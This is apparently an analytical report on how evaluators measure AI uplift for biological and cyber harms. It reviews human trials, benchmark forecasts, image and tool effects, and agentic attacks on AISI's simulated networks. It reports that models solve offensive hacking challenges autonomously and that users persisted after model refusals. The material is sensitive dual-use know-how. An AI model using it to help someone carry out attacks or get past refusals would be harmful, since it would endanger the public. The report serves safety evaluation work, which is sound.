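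Anthropic allowed for the difference in trial length by comparing each model with the internet-only group from its own trial. That removes the effect of the extra time only if time raises both groups' scores in the same proportion. Dividing the Opus 4.5 group's score by the internet-only score from the two-day trial gives a ratio of about 2.4, but this would overstate the uplift because the extra days probably helped the people with Opus 4.5 too. Nobody knows what their ratio would have been after two days.

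The difference matters because Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, and Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat a ratio above 2 as an important warning sign. It had decided the same about an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic calls both thresholds highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol useless, and success at writing protocols may correlate poorly with success in carrying them out.

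*Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a 2026 model), reports later results, in which participants averaged 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. If the total is still 18, Mythos Preview crossed the earlier threshold, although nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this task than the older Opus 4.5, but it is at least as likely that trials of this size sometimes rank successive models in the wrong order.

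Amazon has used a repeated trial to test its safeguards. Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work there, collected attack plans from 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found what they call material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then added targeted training data and updated its content filter, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds for material uplift. Because those thresholds require a statistically significant difference between groups, a retest with fewer people is more likely to find no material uplift, even if the uplift hasn't changed.

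### What else changes between trials

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift trials or were running them in the summer of 2025. Several of the difficulties they describe would give two trials different results even if the models were equally capable.

The uplift from an unchanged model can rise as users get better at using AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected that someone who had never used generative AI would gain little from it, but that the same person might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. Some of the increase between Anthropic's trials could have come from more experienced participants, though this can't explain differences within a single trial.

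Models can also change without notice. One interviewee preparing a cyber security study noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name hadn't changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. In a three-month study, people who start late may be using a different version from those who start early. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison with the control group may still be fair, but the result applies to a changing system that nobody can test again. Anthropic can avoid this problem because it controls which version its participants use, but outside researchers usually can't.

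The control group is the hardest part of a repeated trial to keep constant, because AI is now part of ordinary software. Suppose people score 25% with 2023 search tools, 50% with the AI built into today's tools, and 75% with a new model. The new model's uplift ratio is 3 against the 2023 tools and 1.5 against today's. If the next generation raises the score with built-in AI to 75% and the score with the newest model to 90%, the ratio falls to 1.2 against the tools of that time but rises to 3.6 against those of 2023. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, because people who always compare a model with the latest tools could overlook a large increase in what everyone can do.

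Anthropic's policy in its 2025 system cards was to measure success relative to the tools available in 2023. This shows the total effect of AI, but it gets harder to do each year because a control group in 2026 can't use the internet of 2023. Reflection instead compared its Beam model with a rival that was already public, which suits a decision about whether to release one more model. Neither baseline is wrong, but researchers can't combine the resulting ratios in one series.

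METR's trials of software developers show how hard it can become to maintain a control group. In 2025 METR found that experienced open-source programmers took about 19% longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Paskov and colleagues cite this result as a reminder that uplift studies don't always find uplift. When METR tried again with newer tools, its early results in 2026 pointed towards a gain in speed, but METR considered them unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others didn't submit tasks they would have disliked doing without it. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimated the gain. The 2025 figure was probably outdated within a year, and by then an updated figure had become difficult to measure.

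### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

As one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, researchers can't simply rerun a human trial on another model when a reviewer asks for it, as they could with a benchmark. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to use benchmarks to fill the gaps between trials. Their method is a regression:

U = β₀ + β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

U is the uplift ratio on a particular task, and each B is a model's score on a benchmark. Each coefficient β is the change in uplift when the corresponding score rises by one point. The paper's version leaves out β₀, the constant that regressions usually include. Researchers would estimate the coefficients from models tested both on the benchmarks and in a human trial. They would then use the equation to predict a new minor version's uplift from its benchmark scores, and run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted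 uplift exceeded some limit.

There is a good case for trying this method, because a human trial can take months and developers release models far more often. Without forecasts, decisions rest on results for older models or on impressions of the benchmarks. An equation is explicit, so researchers can publish its prediction before a trial and then measure its error. The method would also give people a reason to design benchmarks that predict uplift, and each field could have its own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, for example, biology exams for biological risk, and coding and break-in challenges for cyber security. The method resembles the trial-level approach in medicine, with each AI model taking the place of a drug trial.

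But there are far too few results to estimate the coefficients. The planning trials provide three models marked with the same rubric, and Anthropic's system cards contain several other test scores for the same models:

| Model | Uplift ratio | Software problems solved (of 42) | Creative biology score | Weapons questions answered better than experts (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | 9.65 | 0.41 | 18 |
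| Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 15.4 | 0.37 | 17 |
| Opus 4 | 2.53 | 16.6 | 0.45 | 17 |

With two benchmarks and a constant, the equation has three unknown numbers, and three models are just enough to determine them. Using the software and creative biology scores gives

U = −3.05 + 0.092 × software + 8.99 × creative biology

Using the software and weapons scores gives

U = −73.7 + 0.692 × software + 3.81 × weapons questions

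Both equations reproduce all three uplift ratios, apart from rounding. For a hypothetical new model that solves 20 software problems, scores 0.50 in creative biology and beats the experts on 18 weapons questions, the creative biology equation predicts an uplift ratio of 3.3 and the weapons equation predicts 8.7. In a trial where the control group scores 25%, the highest possible ratio is 4. Nothing in the data shows which equation is better, or whether either is any good, because almost any two columns of numbers would have fitted three models perfectly.

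Forecasting uplift from a single benchmark leaves one result to check the forecast against. In the virology trials, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 had uplift ratios of 1.32 and 1.82, and creative biology scores of 0.41 and 0.45. A line through those two points predicts a ratio of about 2.7 for Opus 4.5, which scored 0.524. The measured ratio was 1.97. This isn't a fair test of the method, though a much better one isn't possible with Anthropic's repeated trials. The creative biology scores of the first two models differ by less than their margins of error, and the participants had more time with Opus 4.5.

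Choosing benchmarks after seeing the uplift results makes the problem worse. In the table, the software test ranks the three models in the same order as their uplift results, while the creative biology and weapons tests don't. This is weak evidence that programming skill predicts biological uplift, because a benchmark unrelated to uplift would still rank three models correctly one time in six, and developers report dozens of benchmarks.

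Amazon's results are another reason for caution, because they show that measured uplift can differ even when the quality of a model's advice is about the same. Subject experts judged the model's instructions to be at expert level or better for 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological plans that people wrote with its help, yet Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological domain. This comparison is between kinds of weapon rather than between models.

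Most publicly described multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk have quickly become saturated, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. If every new model scores between 95% and 98%, the scores are almost the same, and an equation that predicts uplift from them can turn a small scoring error into a large error in predicted uplift. Researchers would have to replace benchmarks regularly and test the older models on the new ones, or they would have no data for fitting the equation to the new benchmarks.

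Even with 50 models and fresh benchmarks, the equation would still predict uplift on a written plan, which is a proxy. It would also be fitted to the kinds of model in the data, and a new kind could have a different slope or a bypass effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasts only for minor versions, which avoids the most serious cases of this problem. Their spot checks are important for the same reason. Evaluators who ran human trials only when a forecast was high would never find the models whose uplift the equation had underestimated, so they should also test some models with low forecasts, preferably chosen at random.

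### Scoring how similar two tasks are

Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example for validating proxies takes its probability of 0.88 from a curve with assumed values. The curve's input, a similarity score of 0.78, is equally questionable.

To calculate it, evaluators would score each task from 0 to 1 on 18 features. Four concern the thinking involved, such as complexity, six concern fields of knowledge, four concern resources, and four concern risk, such as how large an effect the task could have. The index appears to be meant as a weighted cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

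S = Σ wᵢpᵢtᵢ / √(Σ wᵢpᵢ² × Σ wᵢtᵢ²)

Here pᵢ and tᵢ are the scores of the proxy and the target on feature i, and wᵢ is the feature's weight. The formula printed in the paper divides by the weighted sums of the scores instead, so its result depends on the scale of the weights. With equal weights that add up to 1, it gives the two example tasks a similarity of 1.08, although the maximum should be 1.

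The standard formula with equal weights gives a similarity of 0.90. The paper's appendix refers to special weights for biosecurity but doesn't list them. The similarity is 0.65 if only the four risk features count and 0.99 if they don't count at all. The risk features are where a safe proxy is supposed to differ from its target, so it isn't obvious how much weight they should have.

A high similarity can also arise by chance. Since no feature can have a negative score, two lists of 18 numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of around 0.75, barely below the example's 0.78. The assumed curve makes these problems hard to notice, because it turns similarities as far apart as 0.65 and 0.99 into probabilities of 86% and 91%.

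The paper is also inconsistent about what makes a proxy valid. The main text requires an R² above 0.25 on data not used to fit the prediction, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. The appendix requires a correlation of only 0.25, so a proxy must explain four times as much of the variation in the target's uplift to meet the main text's standard.

Even the weaker standard would need a great deal of data. Running one trial of a proxy and one of its target with the same model yields a single pair of uplift ratios, so researchers would have to repeat both trials with many models. With five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Researchers would need more than 120 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25. They would then have to do the same for many other pairs of tasks to learn how validity depends on similarity. By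 comparison, the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe the index as an example for others to develop, and it has some value without the probabilities. Evaluators who fill in the 18 scores have to state how they think a proxy resembles its target, so other experts can disagree about a particular feature.

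### Shared tasks and fixed models

The researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend two changes to make a series of trials more useful. One is a shared library of standard tasks, which several organisations would pay for and use. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all ran the same task with the same rubric, each trial would add a point to a common data set, and within a few years a regression might include 20 models instead of three. The tasks could also come with a standard time limit, a standard set of tools for the control group, and a list of what to report. One interviewee complained that it is often impossible to tell from a system card whether participants had a day or a week.

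A drawback of shared tasks is that their answers leak. In its 2025 tests, Anthropic found that models could do very well on some computational biology tasks by looking up results or recalling them from training, although the tasks were meant to test reasoning. A planning task used for five years would have the same problem, so a library would need to keep its tasks confidential and replace some from time to time. Researchers could run old and new tasks side by side for one round to see how the scores compare.

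The interviewees also recommend that developers keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers, through secure access if necessary. Everyone in a trial would then use the same model. Researchers could also use a more informative design, in which each new trial includes a group that uses an old model.

Suppose people scored 50% with an old model in 2025 and 75% with a new one in 2026. If another group uses the old model in 2026, as a small bridging study, and scores 60%, then 10 of the 25 points come from changes in the participants, the marking or the conditions, and 15 come from the new model. Graders could do something similar more cheaply by re-marking a sample of old plans, mixed in with the new ones so that they don't know which are which. Deloitte apparently did a simpler version of this for Sonnet 3.7.

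## What image input and tool access change

The trials of written plans compared successive models on the same kind of work. Developers have also added image input and tools, which let a model receive more kinds of information and do more before it answers. A proxy based on text alone may therefore miss much of the model's help, even though the user still does all the work by hand.

### Which stages change

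Laboratory work goes in cycles. People design an experiment, carry it out, look at the result, work out what went wrong and try again. Image input and tools help at different points:

| Stage | Text only | Added by image input | Added by tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Suggestions from training | Little | Searches, calculations, checks on the design |
| Manual work | Written instructions | Little | Nothing |
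| Observation | Whatever the user describes | The photograph itself | Data files from instruments |
| Diagnosis | Reasoning from the description | Reasoning from the photograph | Data analysis, searches for known faults |

When an experienced biologist reports that her cells have come loose and the liquid has turned cloudy, she has already done much of the diagnosis. A novice may notice only that something looks odd. A novice who can send a photograph doesn't need the right words, but still has to realise that something is worth photographing.

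Image input lets users show the model their cells, but it doesn't enable the model to demonstrate how to hold a pipette. Users would still need demonstrations such as the YouTube videos that participants in the 2025 trial valued.

### What a text-only test leaves out

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) describes several laboratory troubleshooting benchmarks that test whether a model can find the step where a serious mistake has been inserted into a written protocol. But if a novice adds the wrong amount of liquid while following a correct protocol, the text contains no mistake to find.

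A model's score also depends on who writes the question. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80% of failed experiments from an expert's description, 40% from a novice's description and 70% from a novice's photograph. It would score 80% on a text-only benchmark written by experts, with or without image input. But image input would raise novices' rate of correct diagnoses from 40% to 70%, so uplift can increase while the proxy stays the same. The benchmark score would also be closer to novices' results with image input than without it, so evaluators who had learned from the 2025 trial to discount benchmark scores might now discount them too much.

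Text-only tests can also exaggerate progress. Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, introduce 750 research tasks written by experts, many of which come with images, documents or sequence files. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* gives pass rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for GPT-Rosalind, a model that OpenAI developed for the life sciences:

| Model | Text-only tasks (%) | Tasks with files (%) | All tasks (%) |
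|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 25.7 |
| GPT-Rosalind | 45.1 | 28.1 | 36.1 |
| Gain in percentage points | 15.2 | 6.2 | 10.4 |

GPT-Rosalind's advantage is more than twice as large on the text-only tasks as on the tasks with files. Assuming that the text-only result applied to the other tasks would therefore have overstated the model's advantage on them. However, the two sets contain different tasks, so the files may not be the only reason for the gap. OpenAI also built the benchmark and ran the tests itself.

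### Image use in the 2025 trial

Participants in the 2025 novice trial received smartphones from the researchers, and their four hours of training included exercises on the models' image features. Of those with LLMs, 60% uploaded images. Hong and colleagues found that the number of images uploaded did not predict success at cell culture. The odds ratio was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52), where 1 would mean no association.

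This doesn't show that image input was useless, because participants chose when to upload a picture. Participants whose cells were dying had more reason to photograph them than those whose cells were thriving. Doctors face the same problem when they compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't, since sicker patients are more likely to take it.

An invented group of 80 people shows how large the distortion can be:

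| First cultures | Uploads | People | Success rate (%) | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went well | Many | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| Went well | Few | 30 | 80 | 24 |
| Went badly | Many | 30 | 60 | 18 |
| Went badly | Few | 10 | 40 | 4 |

Uploading many pictures raises the success rate by 10 percentage points for people who started well and by 20 for people who started badly. But overall, 27 of the 40 people who uploaded many pictures succeed, compared with 28 of the 40 who uploaded few. This gives an odds ratio of 0.89, slightly below the real trial's result.

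The real analysis was also imprecise. It covered only the LLM group, in which 53 people succeeded at cell culture and 24 did not, and the interval is compatible with considerable benefit or considerable harm. Hong and colleagues restricted it to cell culture because too few people completed the other tasks. The number of pictures also does not show whether they were in focus, whether they included the relevant part of the experiment, or whether the model interpreted them correctly.

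To measure the effect of image input, researchers would have to give everyone the same model and switch off image uploads for a random half. If image input raised the success rate in cell culture from 69% to 80%, they would need about 245 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than three times as many as in the 2025 trial. A cheaper first step would be to collect novices' photographs and descriptions of the same failed experiments and compare the model's diagnoses from each.

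### Raw data and chemical drawings

Many benchmarks include images, but these are often images that scientists selected for a published paper. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that such images may lack the ambiguity of everyday work, in which experiments fail and observations conflict. In November 2026 OpenAI therefore introduced BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks that require an agent to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still have shortcomings in this work.

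BioBasicsBench is closer to the problem a novice has at the bench than a text-only test is. But it begins after the data has been collected, so it doesn't test whether a novice would have taken the right measurement or kept a usable control sample. Because the benchmark tests agents, a higher score could reflect better use of software as well as better interpretation of images.

Another OpenAI benchmark, MedChemBench, separates reading from deciding more clearly. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces the benchmark, which has 99 problems from published drug research. Models have to assemble molecules from drawings, explain experimental results, choose between compounds and predict their properties. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 83.3%.

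One problem required a molecule with a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly ten times out of ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and produced a ring of 15, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 推出 MedChemBench 基准，评估 AI 辅助药物研发能力*. The models had no tools, so tool access can't explain the difference. A newer model can therefore be much better at using the same kind of input, and evidence that an older model gained little from images may quickly become outdated.

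The gains were uneven. IT之家 reports that an Astra model earned 95.4% of the credit for molecular structures but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties. The agents that Reilly and colleagues tested on laboratory decisions had a similar weakness, although each ran in its developer's own software. If this holds for novices' experiments too, image input would help people find out what had happened more than decide what to do next.

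### Tools that calculate and check

Participants in the 2025 trial could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but they had more trouble with cloning, which required the models to analyse DNA sequences. Language models can make mistakes when they compare long strings of letters, whereas ordinary software compares them exactly. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that participants had a bank of 17 pieces of DNA and each of the two constructs needed two of them. There are only 136 possible pairs, so a program could check them all against the intended result. Yet about half of the people with LLMs who requested materials had an unworkable plan.

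Checking matters more when a task depends on several answers. In the earlier example, a task needs five correct answers from a model that is right 80% of the time. If software catches half the wrong answers and the model corrects them, the chance that all five are right rises from 33% to 59%. A benchmark that tests the model without the software would still give it 80%.

Tools help only with mistakes that software can detect. A program can compare two DNA sequences, but it can't detect whether a novice touched the inside of a sterile bottle. The model also has to call the program at the right moment and give it the right input. People without an LLM can use much of the same software, so the uplift comes from the model sparing its users the time and skill needed to operate it.

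Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to models with additional tools. They mention Biomni Lab, a newer biology system that makes fewer errors in sequence analysis and protocol writing. Such a system helps directly with the step where many cloning attempts went wrong, just as the tool-using model in the three-stage example helped at a stage the proxy didn't measure.

### The protein-production experiment

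OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested tool use on a harmless task by connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston and having it look for cheaper ways to make a fluorescent protein. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, combines DNA and the protein-making machinery extracted from cells with salts, energy sources and other reagents. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next round.

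*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions with over 29,000 different recipes, in six rounds over six months. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Another laboratory, led by Michael Jewett, set that record, so it does not show what GPT-5 could achieve before it had tools.

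The largest improvement came in the third round, when GPT-5 first had access to the internet, a computer and data-analysis software. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* lists several other changes in that round, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the tools. GPT-5 also received a preprint of the Jewett group's results and more detailed data from the robots, including error reports and actual incubation times, and Ginkgo improved the DNA template and the lysate.

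The new materials are a serious problem for the comparison because they could explain much of the cost saving. Reagents fell from $60 to $26 a gram, which accounts for only $34 of the $276 saving. Nearly all the rest must have come from spending less on lysate and DNA for each gram of protein. A better recipe reduces that cost by producing more protein from the same amount of lysate, but so could a better lysate.

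The preprint also makes the uplift harder to judge. If GPT-5 improved mainly because it had the previous record-holders' recipe, the uplift over internet access would be small, because a person with a search engine could have found the same information. If it improved because it could analyse its own data, the uplift could be large for someone without that skill. Jewett said that the new recipe was broadly similar to his group's and that he couldn't tell how much their published work had helped. But at least one important idea didn't depend on the preprint or internet access. GPT-5 had already proposed replacing an expensive ingredient with a cheaper one, a change central to Jewett's result, before it had either.

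One tool seems to have made a clearer contribution. Before any experiment began, software checked that the robots could carry out each design. Of 480 plates that GPT-5 designed, only two had fundamental flaws, one of them due to a unit-conversion error in code that GPT-5 had written. This is the error rate of GPT-5 and the checking software combined, so a written test of GPT-5 alone might find many more errors. The two flawed plates also show that some mistakes get past the checks and that a model can introduce new ones when it writes code.

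The experiment has other limits as evidence about tools. Ginkgo's staff had to adjust reagents and stock solutions to make the measurements more consistent. The Decoder reports that the researchers could detect only six of the twelve other proteins they tried. The researchers were also specialists with a robotic laboratory, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the same model.

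### Comparing one model with and without tools

OpenAI and Ginkgo could have separated the causes by running two copies of GPT-5 in the third round, one with tools and one without, on the same new materials. Such controlled comparisons seem to be scarce in biology, but there is a small one in robotics. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which Robocurve asked one of OpenAI's Astra models to stand three bottles upright using robotic arms. Robocurve then gave the model new control tools that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once.

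| Measure | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time (minutes) | 16.6 | 4 |
| AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Both versions had the same allowance of calls to the model. If the tools had made no difference to success, a gap this large would occur only about 3% of the time. The experiment covers one simple task and compares two sets of tools, without testing the model with no tools. Still, success doubled and the cost fell by more than 90% without a new model. Better software for an existing model could likewise make an uplift estimate outdated before the next model is released.

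The evidence on specialised biological design tools is less direct. These AI programs are trained on biological data to do tasks such as proposing new proteins, and using them usually requires some expertise. SecureBio built a benchmark, ABLE, to test whether agents can operate them. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that agents could use protein-design tools effectively but did so inconsistently. In 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model did very well at protein-design workflows and at reproducing published biological AI tools.

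Neither result shows how much the design tools add, because measuring that would require the same agent to attempt the same tasks without them. The results do suggest that newer models can operate tools that previously needed a specialist. An expert might gain little from this, since she could already use the tools. A novice could gain a capability that written advice would not have provided, although someone would still have to physically produce the design and test it in a laboratory.

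On three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested. Knowledge tests and tool-use tests may therefore often rank models in the same order. If so, knowledge tests would be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but they wouldn't show how much a particular model gains from tools.

### When a text-only proxy is still adequate

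A text-only proxy can be adequate if the user can put everything important into words. Trained biologists can describe a failed experiment accurately, so they probably gain less from image input than novices do. Image input probably also matters less when the task is to write a plan, since there is nothing to photograph, although tools could still improve the plan.

It can also be adequate if something else limits success. If nearly everyone fails because of poor manual technique, for example, better calculations won't produce many more successes. But this is hard to establish from older trials, because a failure that looks like a lack of manual skill may partly be a failure to notice what went wrong. Nobody knows how many of the people in the 2025 trial who failed despite a workable cloning plan could have corrected their mistakes if a model had interpreted their results well.

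A text-only result that shows worrying uplift remains useful after a developer adds image input and tools. Users can ignore the new features, so adding them is unlikely to make the model safe. A reassuring text-only result is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't set an upper bound on the uplift the new features could add.

Without repeating the whole trial, evaluators could check whether an older text-only result still applies. For a sample of failed experiments, they could give the same model a novice's description, then the novice's photograph, then the data files and analysis software. If its advice were equally good each time, the older result would probably still apply to diagnosis. If the photograph or the software made a large difference, evaluators would need a new trial with people, because novices might not be able to act on the better advice.

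## What changes when agents carry out the steps themselves

In the uplift trials so far, people had to understand a model's advice, act on it, notice when it was wrong and keep trying after a failure. When the work happens on a computer, an agent can take over all of this. The user states a goal, and the agent plans the steps, carries them out, reads the error messages and tries again.

Agents are the hardest case for uplift proxies. When an agent carries out the steps, the user's understanding and persistence no longer limit what gets done, so a proxy that depends on either can understate the harm. Someone who leaves everything to an agent may learn nothing and do badly on a knowledge test, yet still complete the task. This bypass effect could be very large.

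An agent can design an experiment, but unless it controls laboratory equipment, a person still has to do the physical work. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the main barrier for an untrained person in biology is often skill rather than knowledge. A novice with a laptop and an agent still faces that barrier. Skill matters less when the agent directs robots, as in the protein-production experiment, but few people have access to a robotic laboratory.

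### Three conditions and the synergy ratio

Most uplift trials compare people who have an AI system with people who don't. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition, in which the AI system attempts the same task by itself. Without it, researchers can't tell whether participants contributed anything or only passed on the model's work. To compare the three conditions, they propose a synergy ratio alongside the uplift ratio U:

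S = (people with the AI system) / max(people alone, AI system alone)

The denominator is the better of the two separate results. If S is above 1, people and the system do better together than either does separately. Some invented success rates show how the two ratios can move in opposite directions:

| System | People alone (%) | AI alone (%) | People with AI (%) | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
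| Chat assistant | 10 | 20 | 30 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Tool-using model | 10 | 50 | 60 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Agent | 10 | 90 | 90 | 9 | 1.0 |

Uplift is three times as high with the agent as with the chat assistant, while synergy falls to 1. People who use the chat assistant succeed 1.5 times as often as the assistant does alone, so their own judgement adds something. Their judgement adds nothing with the agent, which does the task itself, and anyone who can start it will succeed 90% of the time.

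When the system alone does better than people alone, U equals S times the system's result divided by the people's result. For the chat assistant that is 1.5 × 2 = 3, and for the agent 1 × 9 = 9. Once S settles at 1, evaluators could estimate uplift by running the agent without participants, which is much quicker than a human trial. Benchmark scores would also be a better guide to what users can achieve than they were in the 2025 laboratory trial.

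Synergy can also approach 1 from below. Zhang and colleagues included all three conditions in their study of computer-based biology. On one test, the best model scored 49% alone and novices with LLMs scored 25%, so S was about 0.5. The novices would have scored higher by submitting that model's answers unchanged. When S is below 1, a rise in S is the warning sign, because it means users are losing less of the model's ability.

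The ratio is less useful for work done by hand. A model without a robot can't grow cells, so it scores zero on its own and S equals U. For cell culture in the 2025 trial, both are 1.25. S can also be 1 even when users affect the results, if they rescue some of the agent's attempts and spoil about as many others.

### Human uplift trials in cyber security

Cyber security provides the best evidence on agents because the whole attack takes place on computers. Meta's earlier trial with 62 volunteers found no significant uplift. RAND ran a larger trial between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In RAND's trial, 157 people attempted three practice attacks, each from beginning to end, and half of them could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating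 the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

In RAND's trial, access to the models generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack. Hardly anyone finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it, and 5 points higher for people with a technical background. The trial was small for detecting differences of this size. If 30% of unaided novices can complete an attack, researchers need about 110 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gain. RAND had about 78 people with AI, including the technical participants.

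The models helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think this early help gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making every step easier. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The result therefore depended heavily on what users understood and how long they persisted.

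RAND then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude models available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for a total cost of less than $20. The people in the trial had had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only when a program froze. One model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on a target system.

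This second test is close to Vaccaro and colleagues' AI-alone condition. It suggests that the trial's finding of little uplift was already a poor guide to the danger when RAND published it in May 2026. But the models in the second test were newer and also worked as agents instead of chatbots. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers could run the 2025 models as agents and give novices the 2026 models as chatbots. If the 2025 models could also solve the challenges as agents, the original trial missed a danger that already existed. If they couldn't, better models would explain at least part of the change.

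No novices took part in the second test either. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That is plausible given how simple the prompts were, but some novices might give up the first time a program freezes.

Results from a hacking competition suggest that skill can still matter. Hack The Box, a cyber security company, compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that didn't. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports large productivity gains for experienced teams but worse results for less-skilled ones. The company did not assign teams to the two groups at random, so the less-skilled teams with agents may have been weaker to begin with. It also did not test the agents alone. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one novice who used an agent on challenges from a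 past competition, and compares the novice's results with those of 29 earlier contestants. A case study like this can show how a novice learns to work with an agent, but not how much uplift novices get on average.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has tested models on hacking tasks since 2023. It began by questioning them in a chat, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In February 2024, DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* found no evidence yet that LLMs could complete several phases of an attack without human help. Around that time, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

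A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, but an attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

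A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The results also cover a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
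| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models with confidence. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as 6 against 3 would still occur about a quarter of the time. But AISI reasonably concludes from the newer version that estimates can change without the release of a new model. An evaluator relying on the April result for "Mythos Preview" could have had an outdated estimate within weeks.

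The shorter tests had not predicted such rapid progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had managed 16-minute tasks, so at that rate a model released seven months later would manage tasks of about 45 minutes. Instead, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had few human timings for them, but the newest models had clearly exceeded the trend.

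It is also hard to predict from short challenges how often a model will complete a long attack. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges. If it had the same chance at each of 32 independent steps and one try per step, it would complete the attack about once in 24,000 attempts. With two tries per step the chance would be 9%, and with three it would be 53%. The real steps vary in difficulty and are not independent, so these figures are only an illustration. The same score on short challenges can therefore go with a tiny chance of completing the attack or a substantial one, depending on whether the agent notices its failures and tries again, which a chat assistant can't do without its user.

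Short challenges later became so easy that they no longer distinguished the leading models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked similar partly because many of the benchmarks used to compare them were nearly saturated. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

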